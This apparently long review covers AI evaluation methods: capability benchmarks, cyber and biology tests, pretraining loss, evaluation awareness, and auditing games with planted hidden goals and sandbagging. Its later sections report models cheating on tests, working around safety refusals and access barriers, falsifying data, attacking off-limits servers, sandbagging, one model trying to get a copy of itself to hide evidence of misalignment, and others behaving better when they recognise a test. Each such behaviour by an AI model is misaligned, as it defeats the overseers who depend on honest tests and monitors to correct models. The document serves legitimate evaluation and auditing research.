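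METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tests can help answer the first question, but they help little with the second, because a model's scores are weak evidence of how its predecessors changed the pace of work there. METR did not try to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties.

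On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that extended the time horizon. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It also used the METR Capability Index (MCI), which summarises performance in a single score. The update's appendices cover how METR estimated difficulty and include diagnostics for the time horizon, the kind of check that Fithian had recommended six weeks earlier.

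The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can score, but models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. They also struggled to design useful evaluations, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 had improved. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, works best when a program can check those results. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

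METR can use the new tasks to measure more capable models, but human graders are slower than a program and may disagree with each other. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of AI hype, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test that leaves even more room for models to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent research paper that the models had never seen. The human researchers' technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents achieved at best 15% of that technique's performance gain.

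This test is far from saturated and has a clear human reference point, but it covers only one discovery so far, and agents might do much better or worse on another. The reference paper will eventually enter the training data of new models, after which the test will no longer show whether they can invent the technique. Epoch AI would then need a new paper that no model had seen, and new experiments based on it.

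### Hacking and biology

Tests of hacking ability became too easy for the best models even faster. Cybench, which researchers at Stanford released in August 2024, has 40 tasks from hacking contests that took the fastest human teams between two minutes and almost 25 hours each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, solved 17.5% of them without guidance, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations. It scored close to 100% on Cybench with 30 attempts at each task.

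Evaluators replaced these puzzles with longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published by AISI in March 2026, tested models on two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack.

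The scores also depended on how much AISI let the models write. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. A score at 10 million tokens is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do by paying for more, which takes no extra technical skill. To argue that a model can't carry out an attack, an evaluator has to choose a budget that no likely attacker would exceed. That budget grows as tokens get cheaper, so an old result becomes less reassuring even though the model has not changed.

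In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on the simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had published its study of the network only a month earlier. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. More realistic tests would better show whether it could, but they need strict isolation because models have broken into real systems during cyber tests.

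In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and agreed that the ability to exploit flaws had improved, estimating that it was about seven months ahead of trend. It found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. Exploitation is easier to measure because an exploit either works or doesn't. A count of discovered flaws is harder to interpret because it also depends on how much code someone searches and how much they spend, and some of the flaws may not matter.

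In biology, models outscored experts while still falling well short of full marks. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. A better model could still score higher, but evaluators could no longer use the test to argue that o3 knew less than a specialist. The test also didn't measure whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help.

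### Trials with people

A human uplift trial addresses that last question directly by giving some people access to a model, withholding it from others and comparing how the two groups perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either with or without language models. Their laboratory tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

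These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a modest decrease in the chance of success and a more than twofold increase.

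The trial is still better evidence about novices than any question-and-answer test, and it suggests that the models of the time did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But the participants worked from June to August 2025, and developers had released several stronger models by the time the results appeared. Repeating the trial for every release would be impractical.

METR has also had difficulty measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first randomised trial, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. But by then developers often ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time individual tasks. Some also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those may be the tasks where AI helps most, in which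 case the trial would understate its effect.

Asking people how much AI improves their productivity is easier than measuring it. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of around fourfold from Mythos Preview, and respondents to METR's own survey reported a gain of around twofold. Both figures came with strong warnings against taking them literally. Developers in the first METR trial believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

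### Combining many benchmarks

A statistical index can keep working after some of its component tests have saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the same curve as METR's, except that the difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of from human working time. If two models have never taken the same test, the index can still compare them through other models that took both tests. It needs no human baselines.

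Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of AI progress by fitting several curves to past results on four capability metrics and checking which curve best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The agreement between metrics is weaker evidence if they share benchmarks or favour the same kinds of problem, because one flaw could then create the appearance of acceleration in several of them.

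An index also has no natural unit, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, and overseers cannot learn from either what a model can now do. Analysts sometimes translate index scores into time horizons, but few models have reliable figures for both, and the strongest models have the least reliable horizons. If a model scores near 100% on every component, the index does not measure how far its ability exceeds what those components test.

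### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids tasks altogether. Before developers teach a model to follow instructions or use tools, they train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually appears, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

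Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to write tasks or time people doing them, and there is no scoring program for the model to exploit.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models this way and use the results to inform shared safety standards. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use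 natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

How much this reflects AI progress in general is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. A model released around March 2026 put two years of accumulated research into use at once, and larger training runs followed. On this account, the steep line is a one-off recovery that shouldn't be extrapolated. Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, fit that explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was smaller, partly because its loss had kept falling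 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are individually harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even if the model understands the text equally well. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of unseen code was small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the acceleration, which came almost two years after the tokenizer change.

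The more serious limitation is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but index scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were also close in loss despite being almost three years apart, so tracking loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

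In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss fell quickly, but neither ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching break in its trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. A model can improve on benchmarks by making better use of a long chain of reasoning while its loss hardly changes, and a model with much lower loss may gain less from writing at length. METR reviews these notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation would fit AISI's hacking results, where the same model did much better with a larger token budget.

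Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A company at the limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train its next model.

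## Experiments on whether models behave differently when tested

A model can pass a test by behaving well only during tests. To find out whether models do this, researchers have to distinguish between recognizing a test, saying so in the chain of thought, and acting differently because of it. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still act as it would have otherwise.

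### How researchers measure each one

A model's ability to recognize a test is the easiest part to show. Researchers collect transcripts from tests and from real use and check whether a model can tell them apart. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models told them apart substantially better than chance.

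Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a difference in a model's internal activity between tests and ordinary use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that recognition of tests increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the signal in all six of its models. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training, the signal was present before any training as an assistant. Models therefore seem to learn what tests look like from ordinary text. But a probe may be detecting exam-like wording that the model makes no use of.

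Researchers count spoken test awareness by having a second model read the first model's chain of thought and flag any mention of a test. Developers report this measure most often because it is inexpensive, but it misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the chain of thought.

To measure how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same, then compare what it does. They can add a sentence to the prompt or steer the model, which means strengthening or weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with tests. Models recognise tests more often than they change their behaviour in response. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two conditions, and a 2026 study that found a model's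 stated awareness of being tested had little effect on its behaviour.

The effect can also go in either direction. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about tests into those that treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and those that treated it as a test of its boundaries. Compliance rates were 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind. An experiment that suppresses both kinds at once could therefore find a small average effect because two large, opposing effects offset each other.

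By 2025, developers were discounting their own test results because models might behave differently when tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to evaluation awareness. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic then said it was withholding the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were variations on three extreme scenarios, including one in which the model could commit blackmail. Haiku often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognized the tests when it did not write this.

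### Changing the user and keeping the task

Models can also behave differently depending on who is asking. In a study Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept each task the same and changed only the user's identity. They worked mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model the email address on the user's account. They also supplied a memory file with the user's name and occupation or employer.

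The 280 identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people in AI, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each unknown AI person had the same employer as one of the well-known AI people but a name from the ordinary group. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of working at a company such as Anthropic.

Claude did the same four tasks for every identity, with about 100 items in each task. It rated its confidence that it would stick to its choice in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving difficult exam questions, graded an assistant's answers, and responded to requests that were close to harmful. The right answers did not depend on who the user was.

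The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points and its grades by 0.11 out of 10. It was also more likely to reason before answering, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. Unknown people at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. On average, Claude refused well-known AI people about as often as anyone else.

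Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary group. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. Claude was therefore more cautious with AI researchers only in some ways. It was more modest about itself with Askell, but it also gave her more help with doubtful requests.

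Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with her name in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, GLM-4.6 in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% of cases, but their answers still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, mentioning the user in 63% of cases and the possibility of a test in 7.5%.

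For some closed models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have omitted such remarks. But omissions can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers switched off Claude's reasoning, the shift for well-known AI people was still at least 80% as large, so most of the effect did not depend on written reasoning.

The study has a selection problem, as its appendix shows. The researchers scaled up only tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, which excluded tasks with clear-cut answers, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating. They also mostly measured what models said about themselves rather than how well they did a job. The rankings of individuals differ between models too. On GLM-5.2, Askell came 45th and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky came first. But the study raises a problem for test design that does carry over between models.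 Alignment tests usually feature invented people at invented companies, and a model that treats real names differently may behave differently in real use.

How often a model says it is being tested depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models, but in the main Transluce experiment, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 1.5% of trials. Short, ordinary-looking questions give a model little reason to mention a test, so different questions can raise or lower the count.

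### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI tracks a wider category that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This can happen in training as well as in tests. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a second model searched GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought for such reasoning. It found almost none when Sol continued conversations from real use, but significantly more in some tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks. At the same reasoning effort, Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5.

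Some metagaming is harmless. If a test measures whether a model can write in capital letters, it hardly matters that the model also thinks about how a program will check its code. In a programming test, the same thought could lead the model to write code that satisfies the checker and does nothing else. OpenAI therefore had the second model rate, from 0 to 100, how badly the metagaming undermined each result. In September it named the harmful kind "oversight gaming", meaning that the model acts on its thoughts about oversight in a way that defeats the test's purpose.

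OpenAI acknowledges that this rating does not establish causation. The second model guesses from the text whether the first would have acted differently without the thought, but no one reruns the task with the thought removed. Written metagaming also decreased during training on some of the tests. The model may have stopped reasoning about graders, or it may have stopped writing that reasoning down.

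### METR's argument from GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol cheated on tasks in METR's evaluation, and OpenAI reported that the model had also tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took OpenAI's detection of misconduct as a sign that the company would also catch something worse, but warned that a cleaner record in later models could mean better concealment. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively, telling METR what it found, and avoiding training against the chain of thought, because that could teach a model to hide its intentions.

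The warning about later models rests on simple arithmetic:

observed rate = actual rate × share detected

If the observed rate of misbehavior halves, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or the monitor may be catching 45% of cases where it used to catch 90%. Catching some misbehavior proves that the share detected is above zero, which a clean record doesn't prove.

Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, and a monitor that catches overt misconduct may still miss more careful misconduct. METR's reassuring inference therefore holds only to the extent that the two kinds leave similar traces. METR added that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether training has taught a model to evade monitors, because answering that question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

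### GPT-6 Astra as a test of the argument

The drop in misconduct that METR had described came about ten weeks after OpenAI previewed Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported large improvements in almost every test of whether the model respects limits:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
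| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in replayed company work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

There are good reasons to think Astra's conduct really improved. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them. The improvement also appears in quite different settings, including one that an outside evaluator designed.

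But Astra also mentioned tests more often. In the replayed company work, its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

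By a rough calculation, awareness could explain the difference between Astra and Sol only if Astra recognized the test in almost every run. If Astra falsifies data only when it does not recognize the test, and it recognizes the test half the time, its rate outside tests would be twice the measured rate, or 0.34%. For that rate to be as high as Sol's 36%, Astra would have to recognize the test in about 99.5% of runs, nearly half of them without saying so. The spoken awareness that Apollo counted is too rare to account for the difference.

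The last row of the table is more open to doubt because OpenAI identified misconduct there by judging the chain of thought, and it reports that Astra's is shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This controls for stated awareness of testing, but not for Astra's less revealing chain of thought.

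AISI's part of the evaluation shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make it look more dangerous than it is. AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated targets such as open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognizes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. AISI did not assume this, because models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated.

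Claude Fable 5.2 provided a second case in November. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of honeypot tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. peralice then added a sentence to one environment in which Fable 5.2 did cheat, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

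This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Unlike the Astra results, though, it involves a direct intervention. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression was that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypots made the newer model look more honest than it was, the outcome METR had warned about.

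### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to remove any signs that would let a model recognize a test. OpenAI's deployment simulation, the source of the replayed company work above, aims to do this. Its best result so far is the forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit serious violations more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's actual use inside the company. For misbehaviour in ChatGPT, replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations typically gave rates within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones.

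For agents the copy is still imperfect, because a simulator has to stand in for files and outside services. When a judge model had to pick the real run from pairs of Astra's replays and the originals, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable to it. Astra's rate of evaluation awareness was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, although several different models had produced the originals. Metagaming rates, however, were almost identical in the replays and in real use.

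A harder limit is that ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Neither Sol nor Astra received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, 54,218 tasks without such a flag put the rate below about one in 18,000, assuming that the monitor would have caught every case and that the tasks were representative. But few of those tasks would have given a model with such a plan any reason to act on it. Testers have to stage a scenario to create that reason, and models tend to recognize staged scenarios as tests.

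### White-box checks

The other remedy is to look for awareness of testing inside the model. When Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress its representation of tests, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful operator instructions, while most other behaviour hardly changed. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be easier to misuse in real life than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested may be one of the ways it spots suspicious requests. In the second case, it would run the same check with real users, and the steering removed a useful defence. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be difficult to find out which explanation is right.

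Claude Mythos Preview responded to the same treatment in much the same way, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This is more informative than an ordinary clean test because the model still behaved well after an attempt to remove one possible cause of its good behavior.

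This reasoning holds only if steering works, and steering may work only partly. In Opus 4.6, steering made the model say less about tests but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of them. In June, Anthropic also described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always spoken, and introduced more detailed ways to measure it.

By November Anthropic was scoring transcripts from its behavioural audits on a scale of 1 to 10. An investigator examines the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge assigns the score. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test is linked to a specific choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives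 little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% would include transcripts in which the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, as well as those in which it acted recklessly because it thought nothing was real.

Some researchers set aside the transcripts in which a model mentions a test. Anthropic chose its main case studies for one 2026 audit this way, citing Schoen and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic said this precaution was far from enough.

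To test whether tools for detecting and suppressing unspoken awareness work, researchers need a model whose awareness they already know about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show unspoken awareness through a marker in its output. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Saying that the model was in deployment did much less, perhaps because someone can evaluate a deployed model too. Steering the model's internal activity with vectors, the kind of method Anthropic used on Opus 4.6, worked less well than a sentence in the prompt.

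## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

A model with a known marker for unspoken awareness lets researchers check one detection tool. Auditing games apply the same idea to a whole audit. A red team trains a fault into a model, such as a hidden goal, a bias or a habit of sandbagging, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. Because the red team knows the fault, researchers can count how often the blue team finds it. They can't score an audit of an ordinary model this way, because if the audit finds nothing, they can't tell whether it missed a fault or there was none. If the red team also hands over models without a fault, the game measures false alarms too. A high catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, because an auditor who flags every model will catch every faulty one.

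### A game with a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues describe an influential auditing game they ran at Anthropic. Their model's hidden goal was to exploit biases in its reward model, the program that grades answers during training, to get high scores. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted the goal with synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then trained the model not to disclose it. The copy learned dozens of habits that all served this goal.

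Three of the four human teams in the original game found the goal (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One of the teams' tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. Because only four teams played, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game is hard to repeat with people because it needs players who don't already know the answer.

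AI agents can play an auditing game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to the agent's success, and an outside auditor with black-box access would have neither. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

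A second agent, which builds tests for a behaviour named by a researcher, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third looked for concerning behaviour of any kind and found 7 of 10 planted faults, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

### Ten ways to look for sandbagging

Unlike the audit by Marks and colleagues, the game that UK AISI published in December 2025 included models without planted faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), two of the five models underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could use the passwords to prove that these models could do better.

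The first sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a broad range of tasks. The second, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. Its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools. The red team gave the three benign models oddities that might attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team had an unpadded copy of that model as a trusted reference.

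In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It judged only one of the five correctly. It gave each benign model a probability of more than 90% of sandbagging, and the only model it considered fit to deploy was Cedar, a sandbagger. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and became less suspicious of Maple, but it still accused Baobab and Yew and now mistook Oak for a benign model. It got two of the five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin would do on average. The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team gave it a probability of at least 90%, but that doesn't explain why it picked the wrong models.

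The researchers assessed ten methods, some of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers:

| Method | Results on the sandbaggers | False alarms and other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and some odd failures in Oak | Frequent false alarms, even on Yew |
| Prompting for better performance | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, but did little for Cedar | Benign models often gained as much, sometimes from irrelevant prompts |
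| Having the model write the user's messages | Neither sandbagger gave itself away | Results varied between benign models |
| Probes for deception | Gave a clear signal on Cedar, but failed on Oak | Double negatives set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | Worked on some of Cedar's tasks, but not on Oak | No better overall than probes for deception |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Best scores rose by about 9% where models were sandbagging | They also rose by about 4% where models were performing well |
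| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Found features related to errors, hedging and refusal | A refusal feature also ranked first in the original Llama model |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in Cedar and, after the game, in Oak | Baobab gained 10 points on science questions |
| Training on one answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar, but not on Oak | The trusted model also improved |
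| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement | Scores on most tasks fell |

Training on a correct answer from the same test worked best, and the blue team would probably have caught Oak this way if it had had time to set up training on the hacking puzzles. But the method can't measure how much ability a model was hiding, since it raised Oak's score by about 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a dangerous ability, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. This requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. The training might also work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal than on one with a password.

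The results depended heavily on how the red team built its models. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, grew moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms about the benign models, which had no distracting habits. Some sandbaggers had been trained on examples written by a model told to do badly, and their mistakes looked deliberate, whereas Cedar had been trained to copy a weaker model's real mistakes.

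### Automated auditors and 56 faulty models

Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a success rate. AuditBench provides 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or hostility to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each fault in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models to conceal their faults, some with examples of evasive answers alone and others with penalties for confessing as well.

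The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the agent could do with it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold conversations and set the model's general instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | See how the model continued many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
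| User sampling with a helper model | See what the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Supply the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | Read 50 transcripts from an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote varied inputs and tried them in bulk. Without it, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. In two thirds of the runs where the text-completion tool was available, the agent never called it. Petri, which Anthropic also uses in its audits, found some faults that chat missed, such as deferring to users who are wrong. But agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the audited model only about a third as often and missed other faults. Researchers had validated Bloom, a related tool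 that builds tests for a chosen behaviour, on only a small set of planted faults.

How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the fault into a model affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination, in which the fault was trained with documents and the concealment with examples alone. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which used demonstrations and penalties for confessing. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than plain chat, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better.

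White-box tools followed the same pattern, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowering it by three or four points on models that had learned from penalties not to confess. With sparse autoencoders, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. In another model, the autoencoders correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions and never discovered that the model faked solutions to impossible tasks. Accurate white-box evidence may therefore not help an auditor who can't turn it into a hypothesis.

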